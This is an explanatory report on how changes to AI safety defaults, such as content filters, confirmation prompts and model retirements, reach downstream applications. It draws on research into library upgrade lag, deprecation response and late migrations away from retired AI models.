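# Why downstream integrators keep running outdated AI safety defaults

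## What is a safety default in an AI SDK, and how does a change reach an application?

A safety default is a protective setting that applies unless the developer using the software specifies otherwise. In AI products it may be a filter that blocks hateful text, a rule that an AI agent must ask a person before it acts, or a limit on what a downloaded model file may execute. Vendors revise these settings as they find weaknesses or build better safeguards, but some products that other companies have built on the vendors' software keep the older setting long after a stronger one is available. Few researchers have measured this delay for safety settings specifically, so most of the evidence comes from work on how developers handle outdated software in general.

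### From vendor to end user

A downstream integrator is a developer or company that builds a product on someone else's AI model, API or library. The vendor runs a model on its own computers and lets other programs use it through an application programming interface (API), a defined set of calls that one program can make to another. The vendor also supplies a software development kit (SDK), a library that makes these calls so that integrators don't have to write them by hand. Many integrators add a framework such as LangChain on top of the SDK, which gives them a common way to work with several vendors' models. The integrator's application is built on these layers, and its end users usually don't see them.

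Each layer can specify a safety setting or leave it unset. If the application's code doesn't set a filter threshold, the framework's value applies; if the framework doesn't set one either, the SDK's or the vendor's applies. An integrator who has specified nothing may therefore be using a threshold that a framework's author chose two years ago.

Leaving safety settings unspecified also has different results at different vendors. According to Google's *Safety settings*, the Gemini API has adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round the filters). Any filter the developer doesn't set defaults to Off in Gemini 2.5 and later models. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* also lists built-in protections against severe harms, such as child exploitation, that no developer can modify or disable.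 Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, filters hateful, violent, sexual and self-harm content by default at a medium severity threshold, and checks prompts for jailbreaks. Its customers can reconfigure all of these settings.

Bonorden and Riebisch's *API Deprecation* distinguishes static APIs from remote ones. A static API belongs to a library, framework or SDK, and the integrator holds a copy of the code, so they can keep using an old version. A remote API works over a network, and the supplier runs the code, so the integrator cannot stop the supplier from changing it. The paper reviews 36 studies of deprecation, from a literature search up to October 2021. All but one dealt with static APIs, so this literature is a better guide to library upgrades than to hosted AI models.

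Deprecation is a vendor's announcement that developers should stop using a feature or model, which the vendor will usually remove later. Bonorden and Riebisch break the process into four steps: the supplier decides, the supplier documents the decision, the client learns of it, and the client either updates the code or ignores the notice. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives every deprecated model a shutdown date, when it stops answering requests. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, while preview models may get as little as two weeks. It can shorten any of these notice periods over safety or compliance concerns. OpenAI also tags some models "legacy" because they no longer receive updates, though they may not yet have a shutdown date. Legacy behaviour is a broader term for whatever an application does while it still runs an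 old default, parameter, model or file format.

Whether a new library release reaches an application depends largely on how the project specifies the library's version. A pinned version is an exact version that stays the same until someone edits it. Python developers pin with a double equals sign, as in `SomePackage == 1.2.3`. *Repeatable Installs*, part of the manual for Python's package installer, pip, recommends pinning to protect against bugs and incompatibilities in new releases. The alternative is a floating range, such as `^1.2.0` in npm, the main package manager for JavaScript. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) explains that this range accepts any version from 1.2.0 up to, but excluding, 2.0.0, so a fix released as 1.2.1 arrives at the next install.

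Most of the libraries in a project are transitive dependencies, which the project uses only because another of its libraries needs them. *PyPitfall* (2025), a study of 378,573 Python packages of all kinds, found an average of 2.6 direct dependencies per package and 129.6 transitive ones, counting repeats. An AI SDK can easily be a transitive dependency, installed because a framework needs it. According to He and colleagues, developers usually cannot control whether their dependencies pin or float their own dependencies. An application can still freeze the whole set with a lock file, which records every installed version.

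### The four routes

A change to a safety default can reach an application in four ways. They differ in who has to do something.

| Route | Who must act | If no integrator acts | Does the old behaviour end by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted change: the vendor alters a service on its own servers | The vendor | The application gets the change anyway | Yes, when the vendor makes the change |
| Replacement and shutdown: the vendor offers a new model or endpoint and later switches off the old one | The integrator, before the shutdown date | Requests fail after shutdown, unless the integrator had chosen automatic upgrades | Yes, at shutdown |
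| Library default: a new version of a library behaves differently | The integrator, or the maintainers of a framework in between, by upgrading | A pinned application keeps the old default; a floating one changes at the next install if its range allows | No, if the version is pinned |
| Optional parameter: the vendor adds a setting that code may send | The integrator, by editing the code | Nothing changes | No, unless the vendor makes the parameter compulsory or shuts down the old interface |

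A hosted change reaches applications fastest. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier that screens biology requests to its model Claude Fable 5. The classifier runs on Anthropic's servers, so nobody had to install a new version. Anthropic had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, and it loosened the classifier to let benign ones through while still stopping dual-use research. When the classifier flags a request in Anthropic's products, the less capable Opus 5 answers instead. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the new version cut these handovers by about 85% in the company's tests. OpenAI likewise added checks on its own servers with GPT-5. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach a high risk level gets an error and a warning email, and loses access to the model if such requests continue past a set period, usually seven days.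 OpenAI may change the criteria as usage changes.

Even here the application's code can lag behind, because the integrator gets the protection automatically but still has to write code to handle it sensibly. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a classifier declines a request, the API returns a successful response with the stop reason "refusal", and with no content if the classifier declined the request before any output. An application that never checks the stop reason may show its user a blank reply.

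When a provider replaces a model and shuts down the old one, integrators have a deadline to switch. A developer can keep using an old library by pinning its version but cannot keep using a retired model, as Kim points out in *When the Model Retires* (2026). Someone has to change the model's name, which was hard-coded in 94% of the migrating open-source applications that Kim examined. OpenAI applied the same process to its content filters in April 2025, when it deprecated its text-moderation models in favour of omni-moderation.

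Some vendors let integrators choose in advance how a deployment handles version changes. Microsoft offers three policies for standard deployments of a hosted model. The deployment can move to each new default version as it becomes available, move only when its current version retires, or opt out of automatic upgrades and stop working at retirement. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for continued access to a model after its shutdown date.

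Projects have no deadline for adopting a changed library default. Since version 2.6, the machine-learning library PyTorch has restricted what a model file may execute when a program loads it, unless the program overrides the restriction, according to its *Serialization semantics*. A project pinned to an earlier version never receives the new default. A floating project can also miss a stricter default, even if it receives every small security fix. Under semantic versioning, the numbering convention that npm promotes, a change that breaks existing code belongs in a new major version, and a stricter default often breaks something. A library that follows the convention would then release the change as 2.0.0, which the range `^1.2.0` excludes.

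Optional parameters are the easiest to overlook, because existing code runs as before without them. OpenAI's `safety_identifier`, for example, is a scrambled ID for each end user that lets OpenAI block one abusive person without blocking the integrator's whole organisation. It replaces an earlier parameter called `user`, according to OpenAI's help pages, and OpenAI recommends it but doesn't require it. Anthropic's `fallbacks` parameter, which sends a declined request to another model, also does nothing until a developer adds it.

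### One application, four changes

In an invented example, two developers build a chatbot that advises tenants and can send letters to landlords on their behalf. They finish it in January. The code pins version 1.4.2 of the vendor's SDK, specifies "model-a" as the model, and sets no content filter.

In March the vendor retrains the classifier that screens requests, and the new version applies to the chatbot the same afternoon. The developers find out when a tenant complains that a question about rat poison got an empty reply.

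Version 2.0 of the SDK comes out in May. By default, it prompts a person to confirm before the model sends anything, whereas version 1.4.2 sends immediately. The application is still pinned to 1.4.2, so it keeps sending letters without that check indefinitely.

In June the vendor adds an optional parameter that identifies individual end users. The developers miss the announcement. If one end user abuses the service, the vendor still can't block that person alone and may act against the developers' whole account.

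In the same month, the vendor deprecates model-a and schedules its shutdown for December. The email announcing this goes to a contractor who has left. In December every request fails, one of the developers changes "model-a" to "model-b", and the chatbot works again. The code still sets no filter, so the chatbot now runs model-b's default, which nobody chose and which may be stricter than the old one or may be Off.

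By the new year the chatbot has a current classifier, a current model with whatever filter comes with it, an SDK from the previous January and no user identifiers. The shutdown could also have forced an SDK upgrade. Microsoft versions its models separately from the API that programs use to reach them, but a new model sometimes needs a new API version. Azure's SDK versions usually go with particular API versions, so an integrator may then have to upgrade the SDK just to get the application running again.

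### Old, less protective, exposed

It takes separate evidence to show that version 1.4.2 in that chatbot is old, that it protects less than its successor, and that the application is exposed, so the version's age alone is not enough to call it unsafe.

Age is the easiest measure to calculate because it requires only a version number and a list of release dates. Technical lag is how far the version in use is behind the newest available version, in time or in number of releases. Migration lag is how long an application takes to adopt a replacement, counted from the replacement's release or from the deprecation notice.

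An older version may protect more or less than a newer one, depending on what changed. In July 2024, Google's documentation gave the default for an unset Gemini filter as "Block some" in every category, which is stricter than the current default of Off. Google says it leaves the filters Off because its current models are inherently safer, so the filter setting alone is not enough to tell which application produces more harmful text. New releases can also bring new flaws. The US cybersecurity agency CISA publishes a list of accepted reasons why a known flaw does not affect a product. One of them, given in its *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022), is that the flaw entered the component only in a later version than the one the product ships. Attackers also sometimes take over a library and publish a malicious update, which floating projects may install straight away. This is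 a common argument for pinning, but in simulations by He and colleagues, pinning only the direct dependencies did not reduce this risk, and could increase it, in projects with 498 or more dependencies in total.

Whether an outdated default exposes an application to harm depends on how the application is built. CISA accepts that a product can contain a vulnerable component and still be unaffected, for instance because the faulty code never runs, an attacker cannot control what reaches it, or another protection blocks the attack. If the tenants' chatbot had its own confirmation screen, the SDK's old default would hardly matter. Conversely, an application on version 2.0 would still be exposed if its developers had switched the confirmation off.

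Tools that compare version numbers with lists of known flaws often raise false alarms. *When Static Reachability Says No* (Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, 2026) cites an earlier study by Zhou and colleagues in which 92.0% of such alerts on manually audited repositories were false positives. One remedy is to trace which functions a program can reach and dismiss alerts about the rest. The 2026 paper tested this remedy by running two Python programs and recording which code executed. In one program, 113 of the 123 functions that the analysis had marked as unreachable ran. In the other, 19 of 24 did. All five security findings that the analysis would have dismissed were in code that ran.

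The programs were chosen because two methods of tracing calls disagreed on them, so these are not error rates for Python software in general, and an attacker cannot always exploit code that runs. Still, the result shows that an application can have a matching version number without being exposed, and can be exposed even when a tool's verdict is "not reachable". For a safety default, someone has to check what the application sets explicitly, what input it accepts and what other defences it has, none of which appears in a list of version numbers.

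## How long do developers usually take to leave outdated software?

Many projects never leave an outdated library version. Among open-source Java projects that did upgrade one of five popular libraries, the median wait after a release ranged from about two months to two and a half years, depending on the library. Figures like these come from ordinary software, such as database and testing tools, and measure either how developers respond to a deprecation notice or how old the version in use is. They are only indirect evidence of how developers adopt safety settings.

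### Most deprecated calls stay in the code

In an early study, *How Do Developers React to API Deprecation?*, Robbes, Lungu and Röthlisberger (2012) looked at two communities of developers using the programming language Smalltalk, who kept nearly all their open-source code in one public repository. They searched more than 2,600 projects for uses of 577 deprecated methods (pieces of code that other code can call by name) and of the 186 classes that contained them. They found 113 changes that had led other projects to edit their code, including 20 that nobody had formally marked as deprecated. For the median change, 20% of the projects that used the old feature removed it.

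Abandoned projects account for part of this low response. When the researchers left out projects with fewer than ten commits (saved changes to the code) after the deprecation, the median rose to 40%. It rose to 66% when they also left out projects that had only added more uses of the old feature, some of which had probably stayed on an older version on purpose. Even the 20% is probably too high for deprecations in general, because the researchers included only changes that some projects had acted on.

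Java projects responded even less often. Researchers studied 50 popular Java libraries and 297,254 projects that used them. They first traced 380 uses of deprecated features by hand, from the deprecation to the latest version of each project's code, and found seven outcomes. They then wrote rules to count these outcomes automatically in the 9,317 projects where they found deprecated features.

| What happened to the deprecated call | Traced by hand (380 uses) | Counted automatically (165,216 uses) |
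|---|---|---|
| It stayed in the code | 290 (76%) | 146,076 (88%) |
| Developers switched to another outside library | 28 (7%) | 15,236 (9%) |
| Developers deleted it without a replacement | 23 (6%) | 1,015 (0.6%) |
| Developers went back to an older library version | 19 (5%) | 2,134 (1%) |
| Developers used the recommended replacement | 12 (3%) | 36 (0.02%) |
| Developers used a standard Java feature | 6 (1.5%) | 17 (0.01%) |
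| Developers wrote their own replacement | 2 (0.5%) | 702 (0.4%) |

Only seven of the 9,317 projects adopted the recommended replacement, while 193 went back to an older version, where the warning disappears. In 55% of the cases where the deprecated call stayed, nobody had edited the file, so the developers may not have noticed the deprecation. The same researchers surveyed 79 Java developers, and 69% said they always switch to the recommended replacement, but the researchers suspected that respondents had given the answer they thought was acceptable. A vendor that asks its customers whether they have migrated could also get overly favorable answers.

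The prospect of losing a deprecated feature made little difference. Spring, Hibernate, MyBatis and EasyMock regularly delete deprecated features, but this only affects projects that upgrade their copy of the library. Users of these libraries did nothing about deprecations in over 80% of cases.

There is less evidence on Python, the most common language for machine-learning libraries. An exploratory study of six well-known Python libraries and 1,200 GitHub projects concluded that library maintainers handle deprecation poorly, which makes old calls harder for developers to replace. *Characterization and Automatic Update of Deprecated Machine-Learning API Usages* (2020) describes deprecated calls to machine-learning libraries as widespread because updating them is typically not a priority. *Evolution of Deprecated APIs and Their Replacements in Python Libraries* (2026) matched 830 deprecated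 features with their replacements in 33 libraries and compared when a library deletes the old code with when old calls stop working. Its research questions concern the libraries, not how quickly other projects adopt the replacements.

### The wait before an upgrade

Sawant, Robbes and Bacchelli (2017), in *On the reaction to deprecation of clients of 4 + 1 popular Java APIs*, measured migration lag in the strict sense across 25,357 actively maintained Java projects. They counted the days from a library version's release to the day a project's configuration file switched to it.

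| Library | Releases in the data | Projects that ever updated | Median wait, in days | Middle half of waits, in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EasyMock (testing) | 14 | 10% | 272 | 103–592 |
| Guava (data structures) | 18 | 20% | 72 | 32–139 |
| Guice (connecting program components) | 8 | 8% | 909 | 251–1,150 |
| Hibernate (databases) | 77 | 41% | 63 | 33–368 |
| Spring (application framework) | 40 | 74% | 69 | 37–186 |

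These waiting times cover only projects that updated. For every library except Spring, more than half of the projects were still on their original version when the data ended, so a median across all projects could not be calculated. Guava's 72 days covers only the one-fifth of its users who upgraded.

The 50-library study reported much less upgrading, with no more than 13% of projects for any library, even though it included Spring and Hibernate. It describes the 13% in one place as projects that upgraded and in another as projects that moved to the latest version. If the second description is correct, the findings conflict much less, because a project can upgrade several times and still not be on the latest version.

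Developers who upgraded and dealt with a deprecated call usually did so at once. The median delay after the deprecation became visible to them was 0 days for Guava, Hibernate and Spring, and 25 days for EasyMock. In all 20 same-day cases that Sawant and colleagues inspected, the developers had fixed the call when they upgraded the library. The medians for Spring and Hibernate come from only 10 and 40 projects, and many developers who upgraded left the old calls alone. Among projects that changed version and used deprecated features, 71% of those using EasyMock and 65% of those using Guava responded in some way, compared with only about a third for Hibernate and Spring.

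In the Smalltalk study, Robbes and colleagues also measured how long the first project took to react to each change. The median was two weeks, and for a quarter of the changes the first reaction took 84 days or more. The other projects took longer or never reacted, so two weeks is not a typical project's reaction time.

For a stricter library default, the relevant figure is how long developers wait to upgrade. To use an optional safety parameter, they may have to upgrade and then edit their code, and the Java results suggest that many will upgrade without making the edit.

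### Security advisories

None of the ignored deprecations in the hand-traced Java sample involved a security or performance problem, so developers who leave a harmless old call in place might still act on a safety warning.

Kula, German and colleagues (2017) studied more than 4,600 GitHub projects and 2,700 libraries in *Do Developers Update Their Library Dependencies?* They found that 81.5% of the projects still kept outdated dependencies. Developers whose projects used a vulnerable version were also unlikely to respond to security advisories, which are public notices that particular versions of a library have a flaw. In a survey, 69% of these developers said they hadn't known that their dependencies were vulnerable.

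An advisory is the closest equivalent in this literature to a vendor's notice about a weak safety default, and it is arguably a stronger prompt to upgrade because it names a specific flaw. Most of the developers surveyed said they were unaware of the problem, so the result doesn't show that developers read such warnings and dismiss them. It does at least show that publishing a notice is not enough to make integrators upgrade.

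### Time lag and version lag

Researchers can rarely watch a project until it upgrades, so many measure how outdated it is at a given moment instead. Decan, Mens and Constantinou (2018), in *On the evolution of technical lag in the npm package dependency network*, start from the releases that a project is missing. For a dependency *d* at time *t*, these are the releases that are already out and have a higher version number than any release the project's version requirement allows. Two measures follow:

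*time lag(d, t) = t − release date of the earliest missed release*

*version lag(d, t) = number of missed releases*

Both are zero if the project is missing nothing. A package with several dependencies gets the time lag of its worst one.

The tenants' chatbot, for example, pins version 1.4.2 of its vendor's SDK. Suppose the vendor releases version 1.4.3 on 10 March, version 2.0.0 on 12 May and version 2.1.0 on 3 September. Version 2.0.0 requires a person to confirm before the model sends a letter. On 1 December the chatbot is missing three releases, so its version lag is 3. Its time lag is 266 days, counted from the earliest missed release on 10 March. If the developers had written the range `^1.4.2` instead, the installer would have accepted 1.4.3. The version lag would then be 2 and the time lag 203 days, counted from 12 May.

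If the developers move from the pinned version to 2.1.0 on 15 January, their migration lag for the confirmation step is 248 days, counted from 12 May. On 1 December, an observer could say only that this lag would be at least 203 days. The observer would have to ignore the 266-day time lag, because it started with a release that had nothing to do with confirmation.

The two measures can also differ after an upgrade. On 15 January the chatbot's technical lag falls to zero, but its code still doesn't send the user identifier that the vendor introduced in June. A study of version numbers would count the application as up to date even though part of its legacy behaviour continued.

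Decan and colleagues applied their measure to npm packages, using data up to November 2017. They excluded packages with only one release, no update that year or no connection to other packages, which left 120,084 packages with about 1.4 million releases and 8 million dependencies. In a typical month, 24% of dependencies and 40% of releases were lagging. From 2015 onwards, the lagging releases had a monthly mean time lag of 215 to 267 days and a monthly median of 93 to 192 days. A quarter of them lagged by less than 52 days, and another quarter by more than 284.

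These averages exclude releases with no lag and measure each remaining release at its most outdated, when the package published its next release. But the method can understate lag because it assumes that npm installs the newest version a project allows, whereas a running application may still have a copy installed a year earlier.

Later papers have misinterpreted this result. Kaplan and Qian (2021), in *A Survey on Common Threats in npm and PyPi Registries*, take the average of seven to nine months to mean that developers update a dependency seven to nine months after a new release. That delay is migration lag, which Decan and colleagues did not measure. Panter and Eisty (2026), in *Technical Lag as Latent Technical Debt*, call seven to nine months the typical lag in npm, but it is the mean for lagging releases only, and half of those lagged by roughly three to six months or less.

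### Exposure after a fix exists

Another measure, time to update, is the release date of a package minus the release date of the dependency it uses. *Characterizing Dependency Update Practice Of NPM, PyPI and Cargo Packages* (Rahman, Zahan and colleagues, 2024) shows why this calculation fails when projects accept a range of versions. Version 2.4.3 of Express, a JavaScript web framework, came out in July 2011 and accepted any version of a library called qs from 0.0.6 upwards. By May 2024 the newest version it accepted was 6.12.0, released that month, which gives a time to update of minus 4,680 days. Across npm and PyPI, the main registry of Python packages, such negative values cancelled out the positive ones and left an average near zero.

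Rahman and colleagues instead divide the period in which a package uses a dependency into intervals. A new interval starts with each release of the package or the dependency. For each interval, they work out which version of the dependency an installer would select and check whether it was the newest available. To get the total time out of date, they add up the intervals in which it wasn't.

Express 3.2.1 came out on 30 April 2013 and required exactly qs 0.6.1. A newer qs came out on 2 May, and Express 3.2.2 moved to the current version on 3 May, so Express was out of date for one day.

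Post-fix exposure time counts only the intervals in which the chosen version also has a published vulnerability and a fixed version is available. The researchers then average over the package's dependencies:

*exposure(p) = total exposed time across all dependencies of p ÷ number of dependencies of p*

This average can hide a serious case. If a package has ten dependencies and one of them stays vulnerable for 1,000 days, the package scores 100 days.

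It is also unclear when exposure starts. In the paper's worked example, it starts only after the advisory is published, even though the fixed version came out earlier. But the algorithm doesn't check the advisory's date, so it would count the earlier period too. For a safety default, the equivalent choice is whether to start counting when the safer version comes out or when the vendor tells integrators that the old one is weak.

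| Registry | Mean time out of date, in days | Mean post-fix exposure, in days | Packages in the exposure figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI (Python) | 109 | 436 | 4,930 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 166 | 366 | 313 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 582 | 962 | 219,310 |

The exposure column doesn't show that developers are slower with security fixes than with other updates, because it covers only packages with at least a day of exposure, while the other column includes packages that were never out of date. On PyPI, 128,979 packages went into the first figure and 4,930 into the second.

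Post-fix exposure time is the best model for a study of safety defaults. A researcher could keep the same intervals and count those in which an application still ran the old default after the vendor had released the stricter one.

### The measures in 2026

Panter and Eisty reviewed 18 studies of technical lag published between 2015 and 2025. Ten measured lag in time and six counted missed versions. Others counted outdated packages or known flaws, or recorded how long an available update had gone unused. Panter and Eisty conclude that existing measures don't account enough for the effort and security risk of updating. These measures also don't distinguish neglect from deliberate caution, such as waiting a few weeks in case an attacker has tampered with a new release.

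The review also repeats the confusion between technical lag and migration lag. It defines time lag as the gap between a newer version's release and its adoption, but includes Decan and colleagues' measure, which doesn't require the newer version to have been adopted. Anyone comparing figures across these studies has to check which events mark the start and end of the lag in each.

Docker images bundle an application with the software it needs, and developers often build a new image on top of an existing one, called its parent. According to the review, nearly 70% of popular images built this way had an outdated parent, with a median lag of 5.63 months. An integrator who always installs the newest version of an AI framework could likewise inherit an old SDK from it.

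### What carries over to AI SDKs

Java has no default values for parameters, so the Java studies cannot include one of the most relevant kinds of change, in which a new release alters what a function does when the developer leaves a setting out. Python does have default values. Researchers examined 288 releases of six popular Python frameworks and 5,538 projects built on them. They identified five patterns of change that earlier Java research had not found, all connected with optional parameters or default values, and found that breaking changes were more common than in Java frameworks. A default can change without a deprecation warning, so the share of developers who respond to such warnings is weak evidence of how many would notice a changed default.

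Faster release cycles would affect the two lag measures differently. Suppose two projects are each 180 days behind, one on a library that publishes every 60 days and the other on a library that publishes every ten. The first has missed three releases and the second has missed 18, so the second would look far worse by version lag even though their time lag is the same. Time lag is therefore fairer for comparing an AI SDK with an older library. Some software outside AI is also released frequently. In Decan and colleagues' data, npm packages had averaged only 12 to 22 days between releases since 2012.

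Frequent releases may also make migration look quicker than it is. In the Java data, the median wait was 63 days for users of Hibernate, which had 77 releases, and 909 days for users of Guice, which had eight. Part of this difference could arise because the study counts the wait from the release of the version a developer chooses. A developer who upgrades to the newest Hibernate once a year will usually get a version that is only weeks old, so the recorded wait will be short, even though the project may have spent the rest of the year on a default that Hibernate had already replaced.

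Most of the studies excluded small and short-lived projects, which is another source of error. Sawant and colleagues dropped projects without recent maintenance, and Rahman and colleagues dropped packages with fewer than five versions or less than 30 days between their first and last release. If many AI applications are weekend projects or abandoned prototypes, a larger share of them will keep old defaults than these figures suggest, though many of those applications may have no users left to harm. The studies also used public code, so they provide little evidence about the companies whose products reach the most people.

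Published figures on update lag rarely separate AI libraries from other software. Panter and Eisty's review covers ecosystems including npm, Maven, Docker images, Linux distributions and Android apps, but no AI library. Rahman and colleagues studied PyPI, the registry that distributes LangChain, Transformers (Hugging Face's model library) and vLLM (software for running models). However, they give one average for all Python packages, and their data end in 2023. The release dates and version requirements are in a public database, so the same method could produce a figure for each of these libraries.

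Hosted models differ most from the software in these studies, because shutting down a model ends its old behaviour whether or not the integrator acts. The library figures are therefore a reasonable guide to pinned SDKs and optional parameters, but a poor guide to model retirements, where the open question is whether developers switch before the shutdown.

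## What happens when an AI provider retires a model?

Most open-source developers who replace a retired AI model do so after the provider has shut it down. In the first large study of the question, Kim (2026) puts the share at 82%. That figure measures how late developers change models, which is only a stand-in for how late they adopt a safety setting. Many of the late changes didn't follow a breakdown, so the figure is not a failure rate.

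### How the study found migrations

Kim searched GitHub, the largest public host of open-source code, for commits whose messages combined the name of a retired model or endpoint with a term such as "deprecated", "migrate" or "shutdown". The 22 search strings covered January 2024 to September 2026. After forks (copies of other projects) and duplicates were excluded, 22,555 commits from 17,703 repositories remained.

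Many of these commits had nothing to do with a retirement. Kim compared each message with a table of 46 entries from the providers' deprecation pages and kept a commit only if its message named a retired model and contained a verb such as "replace" or "remove". Kim also excluded commits by automated update tools, commits made more than 30 days before the provider's announcement, and commits that moved an application to the retired model. For example, a developer who wrote "gemini-1.5-flash → gemini-2.0-flash" was adopting a model that Google retired later. This last filter removed a third of the candidates and left 5,139 commits. Of these, 3,933 concerned models that had already shut down, so they could show whether the developer had acted before or after the shutdown date.

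Two graduate researchers then read 300 of the matched commits, 100 each for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, split evenly between before and after the shutdown. Neither saw the other's labels. They agreed closely on five of their six questions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 to 0.95 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). By both researchers' judgement, only 62% of the commits were real migrations. Most of the others updated a list of models or some documentation, or just mentioned the model.

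False matches were more common before the shutdown than after it, so a raw count overstates the share of migrations that happened early. Depending on the provider, 24% to 80% of the early commits were real migrations, compared with 48% to 86% of the late ones. Kim corrected for this by weighting each commit by the share of real migrations in its group. Suppose 70 of 100 matched commits came after the shutdown, and 80% of the late commits and 50% of the early ones were real. The weighted counts are then 56 late migrations and 15 early ones, so the late share rises from 70% to 79%. In the actual data, the correction raised the late share from 72% to 82% (95% confidence interval 79% to 84%).

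### How late developers were

The median migration came 39 days after the shutdown and 158 days after the announcement. The 39-day median includes developers who switched before the shutdown, whose delays count as negative. Of the migrations after the shutdown, 9% came within a week, 27% within a month and 55% within three months.

Popular projects were late about as often as obscure ones. After Kim excluded projects that mainly maintain lists of models, the corrected late share was between 80% and 82% whether a project had no stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark) or more than 100.

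Having an abstraction layer, which is software that sits between an application and several providers so that developers can swap models more easily, didn't help either. Only 3% of migrations took place in code that already had one, and 70% of those were late, compared with 72% of migrations in code without one. Kim concludes that a layer at least makes the fix smaller, but the medians don't support this. Developers added a median of 20 lines in applications with a layer and eight in applications without one, though applications with a layer may be larger.

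Having been through one retirement made no detectable difference to whether developers migrated on time for later ones. In the 85 repositories that went through two or more retirements, 73% of migrations were late both the first time and afterwards. With so few repositories, the true difference could be as large as 13 percentage points either way. Developers did fix their code faster in later retirements, at a median of 22 days after the shutdown, compared with 45 the first time.

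Most of the changes were small. In 94% of migrations, developers edited source code and not just a settings file, so Kim infers that the model's name was hard-coded. In the median case, the name appeared in only one file. Applications that only send prompts to a model needed a median of six added lines. Those built on a fine-tuned model, one the developer has trained further on their own examples, needed a median of 693, because the extra training doesn't carry over to a new base model. Small migrations were no more likely to be on time than large ones (73% were late, compared with 65% of large ones).

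### Late does not mean broken

The coders classified 40% of the real migrations after shutdown as repairs to a running product, 45% as planned changes with no mention of a failure, and 14% as tidying of model lists. These labels don't support the abstract of Kim's paper, which equates migrating after the shutdown date with migrating after the application had started failing. Some of the applications were probably not in use, and some developers may have repaired a failure without describing it. Others may have stopped using the model before the shutdown and removed its name from the code months later.

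The official dates are also less exact than the calculation assumes. In *Deprecation notice*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer gave 16 January as the shutdown date of the coding model codex-mini-latest but noted that it still worked on 20 January. OpenAI now gives the date as 12 February. Google officially shut down the preview version of Gemini 3 Pro, another model in Kim's data, on 9 March 2026 but redirected its name to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. An application that still used the old name would have received answers from the newer model.

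When something did break, the usual symptom was a model-not-found error. In 14 of 180 real migrations (about 8%), the application's own error handling hid the failure. Users saw an apology in the chat window, an empty result or a demo mode. One dog-breed identification app answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Kim doesn't report a case in which the retired model was performing a safety check. If one were, the same kind of error handling would determine whether the check failed open, letting content through unchecked, or failed closed, blocking it.

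Changing the model name didn't always restore service, because some replacements reject settings that the old model accepted. One example is temperature, which controls how varied a model's answers are. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the version of its API dated 21 October 2026 returns an error if a request includes this setting at all.

Retirement was not the only cause of failure. The coders found breakage in 63% of the Anthropic migrations made after shutdown, but also in 42% of those made before it. The shutdown had not yet happened for the second group, so those applications either had other faults or lost access early.

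The sample also leaves out projects that never migrated, and including them would make developers look worse. But it also misses developers who upgrade routinely without naming the old model in the commit message, and they probably migrate on time. One of the search terms was "model_not_found", an error developers normally see only after a model is gone, which skews the sample towards late commits. The 82% therefore covers only migrations that left a recognisable trace in public code, and the share among all applications could be higher or lower.

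### Does longer notice help?

After the correction, 89% of migrations away from Anthropic's models were late, compared with 66% for OpenAI's and 64% for Google's. Anthropic gave the shortest notice, and Kim concludes that notice length is the policy most clearly associated with whether applications break. The table gives the uncorrected share of migrations that were late for each retirement with at least 20 commits.

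| Retired model or endpoint | Provider | Notice, in days | Commits | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Anthropic | 60 | 218 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 61 | 92 | 84% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Anthropic | 62 | 308 | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 62 | 750 | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 76 | 335 | 91% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 114 | 53 | 98% |
| DALL·E 2 and 3 | OpenAI | 179 | 37 | 81% |
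| gpt-4-turbo-preview | OpenAI | 181 | 85 | 59% |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 182 | 29 | 79% |
| gpt-4-vision-preview | OpenAI | 183 | 113 | 97% |
| gpt-4o-realtime-preview | OpenAI | 234 | 105 | 71% |
| Assistants API | OpenAI | 365 | 217 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google | uncertain | 1,053 | 47% |

Kim estimated the effect with a logistic regression, which relates the odds of a late migration (late migrations divided by timely ones) to the length of notice. Google was left out of the main version, and the result, with *a* as a constant, was:

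*ln(odds of late migration) = a − 1.36 × ln(notice in days)*

Doubling the notice period multiplies the odds of a late migration by 2^−1.36, or about 0.39. If 90% of migrations are late with 60 days' notice, the odds are 9 to 1. With 120 days' notice, they fall to about 3.5 to 1 (78% late), and with 240 days' notice, to about 1.4 to 1 (58% late).

The reported p-value, below 0.001, overstates the certainty. All the commits for one retirement share the same notice period, so thousands of commits provide only a dozen or so tests of the effect of notice. Kim compared retirements instead of commits and found a rank correlation of −0.53 between notice and lateness across 13 events, with a p-value of 0.06, which just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

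Much of the pattern comes from the Assistants API, an OpenAI service for building chat assistants, for which only 13% or 14% of migrations were late (the paper gives both figures). Across the 12 retirements in the table with a definite notice period, the rank correlation is about −0.47. Without the Assistants API it shrinks to about −0.31, which could easily occur by chance with 11 events. The other five OpenAI retirements had roughly three times as much notice as Anthropic's, yet 78% of their commits were late, compared with 86% for Anthropic. Developers had 183 days to replace gpt-4-vision-preview, but 97% of the migrations were late.

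The Assistants API is unusual in other ways. Replacing it means rewriting code, which Kim notes may have encouraged developers to plan. They also had more than the official year's notice, because OpenAI announced in March 2025 that it would end the service in 2026. The data end about a month after the shutdown on 26 August 2026. If 27% of late migrations came in the first month, as is usual, the 30 or so in the data would eventually become about 110, and the late share would rise from 14% to about 37%, still the lowest in the table.

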